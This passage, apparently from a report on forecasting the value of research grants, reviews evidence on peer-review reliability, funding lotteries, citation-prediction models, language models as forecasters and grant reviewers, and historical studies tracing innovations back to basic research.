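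The closest recent test uses papers instead of proposals. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, compared ways to choose a few extra papers from 10,625 submissions that a large machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Some funders let a reviewer use a "golden ticket" to fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, and the paper tested a similar rule by choosing submissions with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. This did about as well as a lottery, while choosing those with the highest average score did better. The enthusiastic reviewers' picks ranked nearly 8 percentile points lower for citations than those chosen by average score.

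So reviewers' scores are informative even about rejected work, at least in computer science. But a finished paper is easier to judge than a plan, and Wang could trace later citations for only 70% of the rejected submissions. The Good Science Project, a US group that campaigns for better research funding, wants funders to publish material from unfunded applications, including their scores, so that outsiders can run similar tests on grants.

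A grant's payoff is the difference the money makes, which even a perfect forecast of the applicant's output would not show. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compares successful and unsuccessful UK applicants with similar characteristics. The winners later raised much more research income, but they did not publish significantly more papers or receive significantly more citations. If strong applicants find other ways to do their research, a panel can identify them correctly and still learn little about which grants are worth making.

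### From citations to a payoff in 2046

Citations show that other scientists noticed a piece of work and found it useful for their own papers. Lindner and Nakamura object that authors often choose references to support an argument, and that striking results attract more citations than equally sound but less striking ones. Some papers with over 1,000 citations report results that other laboratories could not reproduce. Citation counts can also undervalue work. A "sleeping beauty", a paper that goes largely uncited for years before it attracts attention, scores close to zero in any test that ends early.

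For a ministry interested in benefits in 2046, each step from review score to citations to benefits weakens the forecast. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.07 with citations, citations have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure) with benefits 20 years later, and the score is related to those benefits only through citations. The score's correlation with the benefits would then be 0.07 × 0.3, or about 0.02. But reviewers may also notice practical promise that citations don't reflect. Li and Agha's 14% gap in patents suggests that they do to some extent, though a patent is still far from being a treatment.

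In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy and three colleagues identified the worst-scored 40% of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007 and searched for links to drugs approved this century. Fourteen drugs had patents that directly acknowledged one of these grants, and more than half of all the drugs studied had patents citing at least one paper these grants funded.

These links show that low-scored grants contributed to medicine, but not that such grants were as valuable as higher-scored ones or that the drugs would not exist without them. If a drug's patents cite work from only three NIH grants chosen at random, there is a 78% chance that at least one comes from the bottom 40%. The links still show that a 20-year forecast for the portfolio should include the grants a panel scored lower.

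### How much reviewers disagree

Forecasts can also fail because an application's score depends on who reads it. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured the reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between applications. It ranged from about 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder.

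Averaging helps. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability

*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

With *r* = 0.18 and between four and five reviewers, the reliability of their average score is 0.50. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 14 reviewers, or eight at the funder whose reviewers agreed most.

Stable differences between reviewers, such as how harshly they score, explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Specialists the funders chose for their expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria would help a little, but they point out that some disagreement is useful because reviewers with different knowledge notice different faults.

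The choice of reviewers can change many funding decisions. Wang describes an Australian study by Graves and colleagues, who simulated redrawing the reviewers of 2,705 applications. Of the 620 funded projects, 59% missed out in some draws, and only 9% of all applications were funded in every draw. In a Finnish experiment, two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of the scores their members had given beforehand.

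Adding reviewers would make decisions more consistent but only slightly better as forecasts. If disagreement is random error, a score's correlation with later results grows with the square root of its reliability, so raising reliability from 0.50 to 0.75 would lift a correlation of 0.07 to about 0.09. Most of what reviewers miss is not in the application. Language models could supply cheap extra reviews, but *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.22 between the models' scores and the experts' averages.

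Panels can also consistently favor the wrong projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025) found that, by all four of its measures of risk, the NIH renewed riskier grants much less often. If a few projects produce most of the payoff, this could reduce the total more than random disagreement among reviewers would. Li and Agha's finding that scores were best at predicting the most cited papers is evidence against such a bias, but it covers only projects that panels had already approved.

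### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise poor applications but can hardly rank the good ones, a funder could choose among the good ones by lottery. Fang and Casadevall (2016) proposed this in *Research Funding*. Reviewers would first pick out the applications with merit, perhaps the best 20 to 30% when there is money to fund 10%, and a computer would then choose among them at random. Losing applications could go into the next draw without a rewrite. Fang and Casadevall argued that the existing system was already a lottery "without the benefits of being random", and they expected their version to save money, reduce bias and make rejection easier to accept.

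Peer review scores still have some value, even if they predict payoff only weakly. Funding the best-scored 10% of applications gives an average percentile score of about 5 (lower is better), while drawing at random from the best 20% gives an average of about 10. By Li and Agha's estimate, that five-point difference would reduce citations by about 8%. Fang and colleagues' steeper slope implies a loss of 48 citations per grant, about 16% of Li and Agha's average. A funder might well accept that loss in return for less work and less bias.

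Drawing lots has less of a downside when it is limited to applications that reviewers cannot separate. Huxiu's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site about why more funders are drawing lots, reports that the Swiss National Science Foundation has done this since 2022. A statistical model gives each application a range of possible ranks. If the range crosses the funding line, the panel may decide by lot.

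Critics of lotteries say that a project's value depends on how well it fits the methods and open questions of its field, and that only experts can judge this fit. This objection is strong against a lottery among all applicants but weak if experts have already approved the applications in the draw. Politicians may also find it hard to tell taxpayers that luck decided where their money went. Applicants seem to mind less. Wang cites a survey of applicants to New Zealand's Health Research Council, which draws lots for one of its schemes. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one.

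Results from funding lotteries so far cover who applies, who gets funded and what the process costs. Huxiu reports that after the British Academy began drawing lots among applications that passed its quality test, applications rose by about 70% and the share from Asian applicants rose from 13% to 19%. A German foundation for university teaching held its lottery first and reviewed only the applications drawn. According to *Lottery before peer review* (2025), funded projects from women rose by 23%, and the process cost an estimated 68% less than ordinary review. These results don't show whether the chosen projects produce better research.

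It will be hard to find out whether experts choose better projects than a lottery does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 43 citations between two groups of grants, a funder would need about 2,800 grants in each. The Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" programme was well designed for such a comparison. From 2017, a jury chose 15 to 20 proposals per round, and the foundation drew more by lot from all the eligible ones. At that rate, reaching 2,800 grants in each group would take well over a hundred rounds. Lotteries still let a funder measure what its grants add, which ordinary funding does not, because chance alone separates winners from losers and the funder can follow both.

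The NIH has loosened the link between scores and money in a different way. Since January 2026, under a funding strategy that NIH (2025) announced, its institutes have had to weigh reviews alongside health priorities and other considerations. NIH (2026) says they may no longer use paylines. In August, NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) described scores as estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability". It proposed telling applicants and staff only whether an application was in the top quarter, the second quarter or below. This would give staff more discretion than a lottery does, so the result would depend on how well staff forecast.

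### Asking applicants to predict the benefits

In 2006 a group chaired by the industrialist Peter Warry urged the UK research councils to increase the economic impact of their spending and to show it more clearly. From 2009 the councils required most applicants to attach a statement of up to two pages, called *Pathways to Impact*, on who might benefit from the research and how the applicants would help them do so.

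The councils said they were asking for a plan and did not expect anyone to predict the impact, but many scientists saw little difference. Some publicly urged reviewers to ignore the statements, arguing, as Polanyi had in 1962, that nobody can foresee the uses of basic research. A microbiologist studying soil bacteria, for example, could promise to talk to drug companies but could not honestly say what the companies would gain.

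The requirement also rewarded optimism, as Hitch had seen with aircraft contracts. In 2017, Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer reported that many of the academics they interviewed in Britain and Australia admitted exaggerating the likely impact of their work to win grants.

UK Research and Innovation, which had taken over the councils, dropped the requirement from March 2020. It said applicants should treat impact as part of the whole proposal, and ministers presented the change as a cut in bureaucracy. After more than ten years of statements, usually without dates or probabilities, the councils had no scored forecasts that could show which applicants, fields or kinds of claim were reliable.

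## Statistical models and language models as forecasters of scientific impact

The UK councils' impact statements left no forecasts to score, but databases record how often scientific papers have been cited, in physics for more than a century. Researchers use these records to build models that forecast from data instead of judgement. In a 2017 essay, Clauset and two colleagues described a widespread belief that such models could be more accurate than experts. Researchers have since turned to language models, which learn from very large collections of text, for much of this work. Nearly all of these models forecast how much attention a piece of research will get, which is easier to measure than the benefits a finance ministry cares about.

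### Early models, 2013 to 2021: a paper's citations

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, built the best-known model of how a paper collects citations. It has three ingredients:

- *preferential attachment*: a paper that many others already cite is more visible, so it attracts more citations
- *ageing*: later work absorbs the paper's ideas, and its novelty fades
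- *fitness*: papers differ in how strongly other scientists respond to them

Multiplying the three gives the relative chance that someone cites the paper at a given moment. Adding this up over time leads to

citations by age *t* = 30 × (e^(*λ* × Φ(*t*)) − 1)

Here *λ* is the paper's fitness relative to other papers, and 30 stands for the number of references in a typical paper. Φ(*t*) rises from 0 at publication towards 1, and two other parameters for each paper set how soon and how gradually it rises. Because Φ(*t*) approaches 1 for every paper, a paper's lifetime citation total depends only on *λ*. The total is 52 if *λ* is 1 and 192 if *λ* is 2.

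To test the model, Wang, Song and Barabási fitted its three numbers to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s, then forecast a range for each paper's citation count in year 30. The true count fell inside the range for 93.5% of the papers. Three older models underestimated the counts of more than half of the papers by a wide margin.

A wide range is more likely to contain the actual count, though, and five years of citations are often consistent with several outcomes. A paper with 37 citations at age five could have a *λ* of 1 and be 80% of the way up its curve, in which case it would end with 52 citations. It could also have a *λ* of 2 and be only 40% of the way up, in which case it would end with 192.

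Wang, Mei and Hicks soon found such errors. In *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), they repeated the analysis and got absurd estimates for 14.75% of papers, with *λ* above 10, which implies more than 660,000 citations each. They concluded that the model forecast worse than a much simpler method, which uses a paper's early citations as a stand-in for its later ones. The model's creators replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the errors came from overfitting, or reading a pattern into noise, and that standard corrections remove them. They also said that their model beat the simpler method even without the corrections.

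An independent comparison partly supports each side. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) followed 4,669 physics papers published from 1960 to 1968 that had at least ten citations in their first five years. They used ten years of citations to forecast each paper's total at 50 years, and sorted the papers into four groups by how early their citations came. For the 36% of papers with the earliest citations, the most accurate forecast was that they would receive no more citations. For the other three groups, the 2013 model had the smallest errors of the four methods compared.

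Its errors were largest for the 374 papers whose citations came latest, still averaging about 40%. About 60% of these papers ended up in the most cited tenth, so they supplied nearly half of that tenth despite being only 8% of all the papers. Two years after publication, their citation counts had looked much like those of the other papers.

Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge that their model cannot predict revivals caused by outside events, which are one source of sleeping beauties. Citations to old papers on superconductivity, for example, jumped after physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. The model also needs a few years of citations to a published paper before it can make a forecast. If the council funds the bacteria project in 2026 and the first paper appears in 2030, the model could make its first forecast in 2035, almost halfway to the ministry's deadline.

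### The random-impact rule

A funder can also forecast a scientist's impact instead of a paper's. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) found that a scientist's most cited paper falls at a random point in the sequence of their papers, which they called the *random-impact rule*. If a microbiologist publishes 60 papers in a career, the most cited one is as likely to be among the last 20 as among the first 20.

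They explained it with a simple model in which a paper's impact is *Q* × *p*. *Q* belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career, while *p* is luck, drawn for each paper from a log-normal distribution that is the same for everyone. If the natural logarithm of *p* has a standard deviation of 1 and one scientist's *Q* is twice another's, a random paper by the first scientist will have more impact than a random paper by the second about 69% of the time. A funder who estimates *Q* from past papers can therefore forecast the average impact of a scientist's next 50 papers fairly well, but can say little about any one of them and nothing about when the best will come.

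*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that the rule also holds in several creative fields outside science. According to the same paper, a high *Q* requires consistently good work, not just a single hit. However, *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) fits careers better with a model that lets a person's level rise for a period. If that model is right, a recent run of successes is a reason to expect more, at least for a while.

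It is less clear that *Q* measures ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) simulated scientists who pick a few papers at random, cite them and copy some of their references. An upgraded version of this model gave results similar to those of Sinatra and colleagues. Why some people's papers keep getting cited may not matter for forecasting citations, but it should matter to a ministry, because a citation gap that comes from copying doesn't show who will produce useful knowledge.

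### An early warning for biotechnology

Weis and Jacobson (2021) claimed in *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research* that their system, DELPHI, could spot important work sooner. It treats the literature as a network and learns how the surroundings of influential papers changed in the years after publication. MIT News reported that in a retrospective test DELPHI identified every pioneering paper on an experts' list of key biotechnologies, sometimes within a year of publication.

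Testing DELPHI on the experts' list of successes doesn't measure false alarms. Suppose 20 landmark papers appear among 10,000, and a system flags 500 papers, including all 20. It would score perfectly on the list, yet 96% of its flags would be wrong. The experts also chose the list after the technologies had succeeded, so the test covered work already known to matter. A stricter test would be to flag recent papers, wait several years, and count the misses and false alarms. Even then, DELPHI could only help a funder decide what to support next, because it can't assess research until a paper exists.

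### Leakage: when a model already knows the answer

Retrospective tests are much harder to trust when the forecaster is a language model, because its training text can include information from after the forecast date. Researchers call this *leakage*. Suppose someone asks a model trained in 2024 which of two papers from 2012 received more citations. Its training text probably mentions the famous one far more often, so the model can recognise that paper without judging its merits.

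Leakage can be less obvious. Suppose researchers train a model on some papers from 2012 and their citation counts, then test it on other papers from 2012. The model may learn that gene-editing papers from that year were heavily cited and apply that pattern to the test papers, though nobody knew it in 2012. Databases that update their records can also leak information, since an author's citation total today includes citations to the paper being forecast.

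The cleanest remedy is to test a model only on papers that appeared after its training cut-off, but a 20-year forecast then takes 20 years to check. The alternative is to train a model only on text from before, say, 2006 and test its forecasts for the years since.

### Citations, patents and prizes: tests from 2026

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *PRESCIENCE*. They collected 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025 and used the first year for training and the second for testing. They recorded the data on authors and references as of each paper's publication date. One of their seven tasks was to forecast a new paper's citations in its first 12 months.

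An AI agent that spent 12 hours designing and testing its own prediction methods made the best forecasts. Its ranking of the papers had a correlation of 0.53 with their true ranking by citations, enough to pick the more cited of two random papers about two times in three. Its average error was 4.3 citations, while the average paper received 5.8. A model that used only a paper's text ranked papers better (correlation 0.46) than one that used only the records of its authors and references (0.37).

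Another task was to forecast how much each of 202 topics would grow or shrink as a share of all papers. Citations to a topic's past papers gave the best ranking of topics, with a correlation of 0.61, but the forecast changes were so badly scaled that predicting the average change for every topic would have been more accurate. The method that best predicted the size of the changes explained only 17% of the variation between topics, over a single year.

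*SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured impact by more than citations. It used 215,928 pairs from 19 fields, and in each pair one paper, dataset or program clearly had more impact than the other. Language models had to pick the one with more impact from the text, so guessing would score 50%. The best system, a small model with extra training on such pairs, averaged 68.5% over seven measures of impact. The table gives its results on the four measures that concern papers themselves.

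| What the model had to predict | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Which paper won an award, such as a Nobel Prize | 84% |
| Which paper got more attention in news and social media | 72% |
| Which paper got more citations | 70% |
| Which paper more patents referred to | 64% |

Much of the models' success on the award test probably comes from recognizing the winning papers. Models with the extra training chose correctly in 90% of the Nobel Prize pairs, against 75% for best-paper awards, and Nobel-winning papers are famous. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may make some cases easy, and that models trained only on earlier text would give a fairer test of forecasting. They also argue that memory is not the main explanation, because the extra training helped a lot and would have helped little if it were. That argument is weak because the extra training included papers from the same years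 as the test, so the models could have learned from it which subjects later became popular.

Of the four results, the patent result is the closest to what a ministry means by payoff, and also the weakest. Both papers in each patent pair already had at least five citations from patents, and one had at least twice as many as the other. The test therefore left out a funder's hardest and most common question, which is whether any patent will cite the work at all.

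### Forecasting what scientists will find

Some systems forecast the content of future research instead of its popularity. The simplest treat a field as a network of concepts and predict which concepts will appear together in papers. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) did this for quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and brain implants, with an AUC between 0.954 and 0.967 for every field and every horizon from one to five years.

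That is very good discrimination, but it is easier to achieve than it looks, because most pairs of concepts are never linked and, for five-year forecasts, the most useful clue was whether the link already existed. When links are rare, even a system with a high AUC produces many false alarms. If one pair in 100 becomes linked, a system with an AUC of 0.95 that catches 85% of these links would typically also flag about 10% of the other pairs, so only about 8% of the pairs it flagged would become linked. Maillart and colleagues say that they forecast links that may come before a breakthrough, and that they have not yet tested whether these links lead to influential work.

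Hakken, a system from Sony AI, makes more specific predictions over longer periods. In *Hakken*, Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026) extracted more than seven million dated facts from biomedical papers, such as that a certain drug prevents a certain disease. The system predicts which undocumented facts of this kind researchers will publish. In one set of tests, Hakken used only facts known by 1990, 2000 or 2010, and Besold and colleagues checked how many of the next decade's discoveries it had predicted.

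Hakken's success fell only slightly as the horizon lengthened. The share of new facts it had predicted, averaged across types of relationship, dropped by 8% between the first two years and the last two. The decline was similar from all three starting dates, and the quality of its ranking stayed about the same. For a council this is one of the more encouraging results in the field, since it suggests that some of what biologists will find in ten years is already implicit in the literature.

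There are two reasons for caution about Hakken's results. First, it includes a language model released in 2024, which may have read about discoveries made after 1990. Besold and colleagues restricted the text they gave the model and think such leakage very unlikely, but they cannot rule it out. An earlier version without a language model did about as well overall in a test that started from 2020, so leakage probably doesn't fully explain Hakken's performance. Second, nobody can count Hakken's false predictions, because a prediction that no one has confirmed in print may be either false or not yet discovered. Hakken made 1.5 million predictions about ageing alone, and a system that makes enough predictions will get many right.

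Biologists chose three of the ageing predictions for laboratory testing, picking the most interesting and plausible candidates. An outside laboratory found supporting evidence for two, both of them links between genes or proteins involved in cancer. This result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%, and because the candidates were hand-picked, it may not hold for the other predictions.

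### Results, citations and payoffs

Predicting the result of a planned experiment, the number of citations a paper will get and the practical benefits of research decades later are different tasks, and the evidence of success differs greatly between them. People often cite success at one as evidence of success at another.

The best-known result on predicting experiments comes from BrainBench, a 2024 neuroscience test. Each question showed two versions of a study's summary, one with the real result and one with an altered one. Language models chose the real version 81% of the time and human experts 63%. In this narrow sense models can forecast findings better than specialists, which is evidence against the broadest reading of Popper's claim that no scientific method can predict new knowledge. But choosing between two stated results is much easier than working out what to study or predicting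 a result without being given options.

Ajith and colleagues later set models a harder task, giving them the main references behind a future paper and asking them to write its title and summary. Another model rated the similarity to the real paper from 1 to 10. Submitting one of the references scored 4.3 on average, and the best system, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that could search the earlier literature, scored 5.9. Models with later training cut-offs did no better, so leakage of the real papers into the training data probably had little effect. Stronger models have appeared since, so the best score would probably be higher today.

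| Task | Who has tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a planned experiment | BrainBench; Besold and colleagues | Models 81%, experts 63%; two of three laboratory tests successful |
| Citations | Wang, Song and Barabási; Ajith and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues | Useful ranking, large errors for single papers |
| Practical payoff decades later | None of these studies | The nearest measure is patent references, with 64% correct on selected pairs |

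A model that was good at the first task would not necessarily be good at the third. Suppose a model correctly predicted how soil bacteria defend themselves against viruses. The council would have the microbiologist's finding early, but by Rosenberg's argument the discovery's uses would depend on other inventions that the model had not predicted. Hakken does not yet estimate when a finding will appear or how much work will follow from it, though Besold and colleagues list both as possible additions.

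### Language models as grant reviewers

Funders also want to know whether language models can score applications. The largest test so far, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026), used 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The applications were confidential, so the team ran six open models on a secure computer and gave them only the sections on the project's vision and approach.

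The best model was the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Its scores, averaged over ten runs, correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average score and at 0.19 with a single reviewer's. Scores from two reviewers of the same application correlated at 0.24, so the model agreed with a reviewer almost as well as another reviewer did. Its correlation with members of the final panels was 0.14, much lower than the 0.38 between panel members. Panel members had seen the reviewers' scores, which may explain part of their agreement.

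All these figures measure how well models agree with people, not how well they forecast. Reviewers' scores are only weakly related to later citations, so a model that only imitated reviewers would forecast citations even less well. A model might also detect things that reviewers miss and forecast better than they do. Finding out which is true requires following the projects, and these applications date only from 2023. A study of proposals to Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, found that older machine-learning methods could predict several project outcomes, but according to Thelwall and colleagues, it did not compare these methods with experts' scores.

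At least one funder already uses language models in a limited role. Sandström and Thelwall describe how la Caixa, a Spanish foundation, has a model identify the weakest proposals and sends these to two people for a quick look. The foundation rejects a proposal without full review only if both reviewers agree that it is weak. This has slightly reduced the number of reviews needed. The model needs little forecasting ability for this task, because it only has to find applications that experts would also reject.

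### Would selecting by model narrow what scientists try?

Applicants already use language models to help write grant applications. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied confidential applications from two large US universities and all public awards by the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. They used word choice to estimate how much of each summary AI had written or altered, then measured how much the project differed from work the same agency had funded the year before.

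Qian and colleagues found that summaries with more signs of AI writing described projects closer to recently funded work. Going from low to high AI use in the summary went with a drop in the project's distinctiveness rank of about 5 percentile points among NSF awards and 4 among NIH awards. They compared applications by the same scientist, so the gap does not arise merely because conventional scientists use AI more, but it could still arise if scientists use AI more for their more conventional proposals. At the NIH, more AI use also went with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more papers, but no clear increase in highly cited ones. They found neither advantage at the NSF.

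A shift of 4 or 5 points is small, and the study concerns writing rather than selection. But models that choose projects could push in the same direction, because they learn from what scientists have done and noticed. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models to write proposals that resemble papers published later. Experts rated the results about as highly as proposals based on real papers, but a good idea that nobody else pursued would score badly on resemblance to later papers. When Ajith and colleagues had their models generate a year of imaginary papers, these were less varied than the real ones and grew more alike as the year went on.

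Heavy tails make this a larger risk. A short record of unusual projects will often contain none of the rare big successes, and a model trained on it may predict that such projects never succeed. A funder who follows the model will then stop supporting them, leaving no new cases to correct the error. If many funders used the same model, they would all make the same mistake, whereas human reviewers disagree enough that an unusual project rejected by one panel might be funded by another. Zhu and colleagues add that scientists would start choosing topics and phrases to raise their scores, and they advise against using such predictions to decide on funding.

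Human panels may do no better, since the NIH's own panels also seem to penalise risk. None of these studies compared the variety of projects chosen by a model with the variety chosen by people. A funder could make that comparison by letting a model allocate part of a budget and allocating another part by lottery among eligible applications. The lottery would also fund some projects that the model would have rejected, so the funder could see whether those rejections were mistakes.

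## Histories of innovations: tracing benefits back to the research behind them

Statistical models work forward from a piece of research to its impact, but since the 1960s other researchers have written histories that start with a product or treatment already in use and trace it back to the research that made it possible. Many of the figures quoted in favour of basic research come from these histories, including the claim that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients.

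### How a tracing works

Suppose that in 2048 hospitals are using a drug that copies the way soil bacteria fight viruses. Someone tracing its history would take four steps:

1. List the discoveries and inventions without which the drug would not exist.
2. Find the paper, patent or notebook that records each one, and list what those depended on in turn.
3. Classify each event, for example as basic research, applied research or development.
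4. Date each event and measure the time from it to the drug.

Tracing an innovation's history produces a percentage, such as the share of events that were basic research, and a lag between the research and the benefit. Both depend on how far back the researcher looks. Someone who stops at 2035 will find chemists and clinical trials. Someone who goes back to 2030 will also find the microbiologist's paper, and someone who goes back to 1915 will find the discovery of viruses that infect bacteria.

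### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In 1965 the US Defense Department wanted to know what its research spending had done for its weapons. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covered 20 pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of military scientists and engineers compared most of these with the older equipment they replaced and looked for new science or technology. They traced each new element back to "events", each of which was a new idea and the work that first tested it. With about three months for each system, they documented 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science.

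In *Project Hindsight*, a summary in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson (1967), two of the project's leaders, attributed the better performance of new weapons to many innovations acting together. They reported that nearly 95% of the 710 research and development events came from a recognised defence need. Most of the science was research on a problem that someone had set, and only 0.3% of the events, about two, came from undirected science.

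This was awkward for the National Science Foundation, which pays for undirected science. It commissioned a research institute in Chicago to produce its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. The study traced five innovations and classed about 70% of the events behind them as "non-mission" research, its term for basic research.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
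|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| What the teams traced | 20 weapons and other military systems, mostly improved versions of older ones | Magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique) |
| How far back they looked | Generally to 1945, and to 1935 for some science | To the 1850s |
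| Share of events with no practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |

### Why the answers differ

A study that looks back only a short way can miss much of the research behind an innovation. The TRACES history of ferrites, magnetic materials used in early computer memory, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895. About 70% of the non-mission events in TRACES took place more than 20 years before the innovation, so a study with a 20-year limit would have missed them.

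By a rough calculation, the 20-year window explains only part of the gap between the two studies. Of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were non-mission, and a 20-year limit would leave 21 of them. Among mission-oriented events, 38% came before the limit. If development work was no more likely to predate it, between 19 and 30 of the other 30 events would remain. Non-mission research would then make up 41% to 53% of what was left, well below 70% but still more than a hundred times Hindsight's figure.

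The choice of products probably matters as much. Hindsight's teams counted only what was new since the previous weapon. If a better radar replaces an older one, the discovery of radio waves doesn't count, because the older radar already relied on it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law in these weapons would far outnumber the recent events on its list. The TRACES researchers instead chose innovations that were new in kind and ended each history when the innovation was introduced, which left out the later engineering that improved it.

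Both studies also counted every event equally, regardless of its importance. In Hindsight the transistor has the same weight as an improved method of welding aluminium. The Hindsight report defends this using the example of a missile's guidance computer. It argues that a transistor would be of little value there if the other components were still large and leaky and the power came from lead batteries, so every advance is essential and deserves equal weight.

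That argument works only within a single weapon. If every advance is essential, removing any one of them loses the whole benefit, which gives no basis for dividing the benefit among them. Engineers might also have needed only months to find a substitute for a particular welding method but decades to find one for the transistor. And the transistor was used in many weapons, as well as in radios and civilian computers. Suppose that each scientific event in Hindsight had been useful in ten systems and each technological event in only one. Science would account for 9% of the events but about half of the uses. The Hindsight report accepts that an advance used in several systems must be worth more, but 20 systems were too few to measure how much more.

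Both studies' findings favored their sponsors. Hindsight, the Defense Department's study, found that the department had paid directly for 85% of the events, although it provided only an estimated 55 to 65% of US spending on such research. The National Science Foundation's study found that innovations begin with the kind of research the foundation supports. Neither sponsor had to falsify anything, because each could choose the products, the time window and the definitions. When an early version of Hindsight circulated in 1966, the foundation raised concerns, and the department rewrote a passage that had called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small".

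The people who supplied the evidence also had interests of their own. The Hindsight team studying the Minuteman II missile found that companies readily supplied reports of their contributions, while government laboratories had often lost the staff or records, or had less reason to make the effort.

The method can be fairly consistent when the rules are fixed. Two Hindsight teams separately studied the same torpedo, and the larger list included about 90% of the events on the smaller one. The proportions of different funders and research organisations were also nearly the same. So the disagreement with TRACES comes mainly from the rules. Because each study's percentage depends on its rules, a finance ministry could not use either one to divide a budget.

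### The same dispute in medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published the best-known tracing study in medicine in *Science* in 1976. They took ten major clinical advances in heart and lung medicine and identified the articles they judged essential to them. They classed 62% of these articles as basic research and found that 41% had no clinical aim at the time. The first figure is higher because a scientist can do basic research with a disease in mind.

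Comroe and Dripps looked back a very long way, 306 years in the case of the electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. Supporters of basic research have cited their study since it was published. In Britain, the research councils' spending on basic research rose from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, thought it would be hard to blame Comroe and Dripps directly for the rise, but noted that people often used their arguments to support such increases.

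Grant and colleagues tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study on the intensive care of newborn babies, but concluded that the method, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They instead surveyed experts to pick the five most important advances, then used databases to trace citations back from the papers behind each one. About 17 years back, between 2% and 21% of the research was basic. In a related study of the papers behind clinical guidelines, the share was 8%, according to *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*.

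These results show that the 62% is unreliable, but they don't provide a better estimate. If basic research tends to come early, as it did in TRACES, a citation trail that covers 17 years will include less of it than one that covers three centuries. Citation trails also miss knowledge that has become so familiar nobody cites its source. Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into their figures.

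### Starting from grants: Project Retrosight

Project Retrosight, led by teams at the research institute RAND Europe and Brunel University, began with grants rather than successes. In *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research*, Wooding, Hanney and colleagues (2014) started from a list of 1,347 grants for heart and stroke research awarded between 1989 and 1993 in Australia, Canada and the UK. They surveyed the grant holders, then drew a random sample that balanced basic and clinical projects, large and small grants, and high and low early estimates of payoff.

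Wooding and colleagues produced 29 case studies, 15 of basic research and 14 of clinical research. For each one, researchers interviewed the lead scientist and others, read documents and analysed citations. Outside experts reviewed the drafts. A panel of nine then rated each project from 0 to 9 on five kinds of benefit, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and rated the projects again. Wooding's team combined the ratings into two scores, one for academic impact (publications, training and later research) and one for wider impact (policies, products, health and the economy).

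Over the 15 to 20 years the study covered, basic projects had more academic impact, while clinical projects had more impact beyond academia. Producing knowledge did not correlate with having this wider impact. Basic projects did better when the scientists had a clinical problem in mind, and clinical projects had greater impact beyond academia when the scientists had thought about how their results might reach practice.

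The lack of correlation matters for forecasting because most tests of peer review and statistical models use citations as a stand-in for payoff. Wooding and colleagues advised funders against doing so. Their result is evidence against a strong link, but the study could easily have missed a weaker one. With only 29 projects, a correlation would need to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant.

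The time limit also favours clinical research. If basic research usually needs more than 20 years to produce benefits, as in TRACES, a study that stops after 15 to 20 years will capture the clinical benefits but miss many of those from basic research. Retrosight's result is therefore most useful to a ministry interested in the same period, and much less useful to one that wants to estimate the total benefit.

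A council also cannot use Retrosight's counts as base rates, because the team deliberately picked about half of the 29 projects from those with high estimated payoff. Of the 29, 23 influenced policies or products, 19 contributed to health and 10 brought wider economic benefits. The standard for contributing was also low. One project on a type of blood-pressure drug counted because it was part of the international literature that justified using the drugs, but doctors might well have adopted them without that project.

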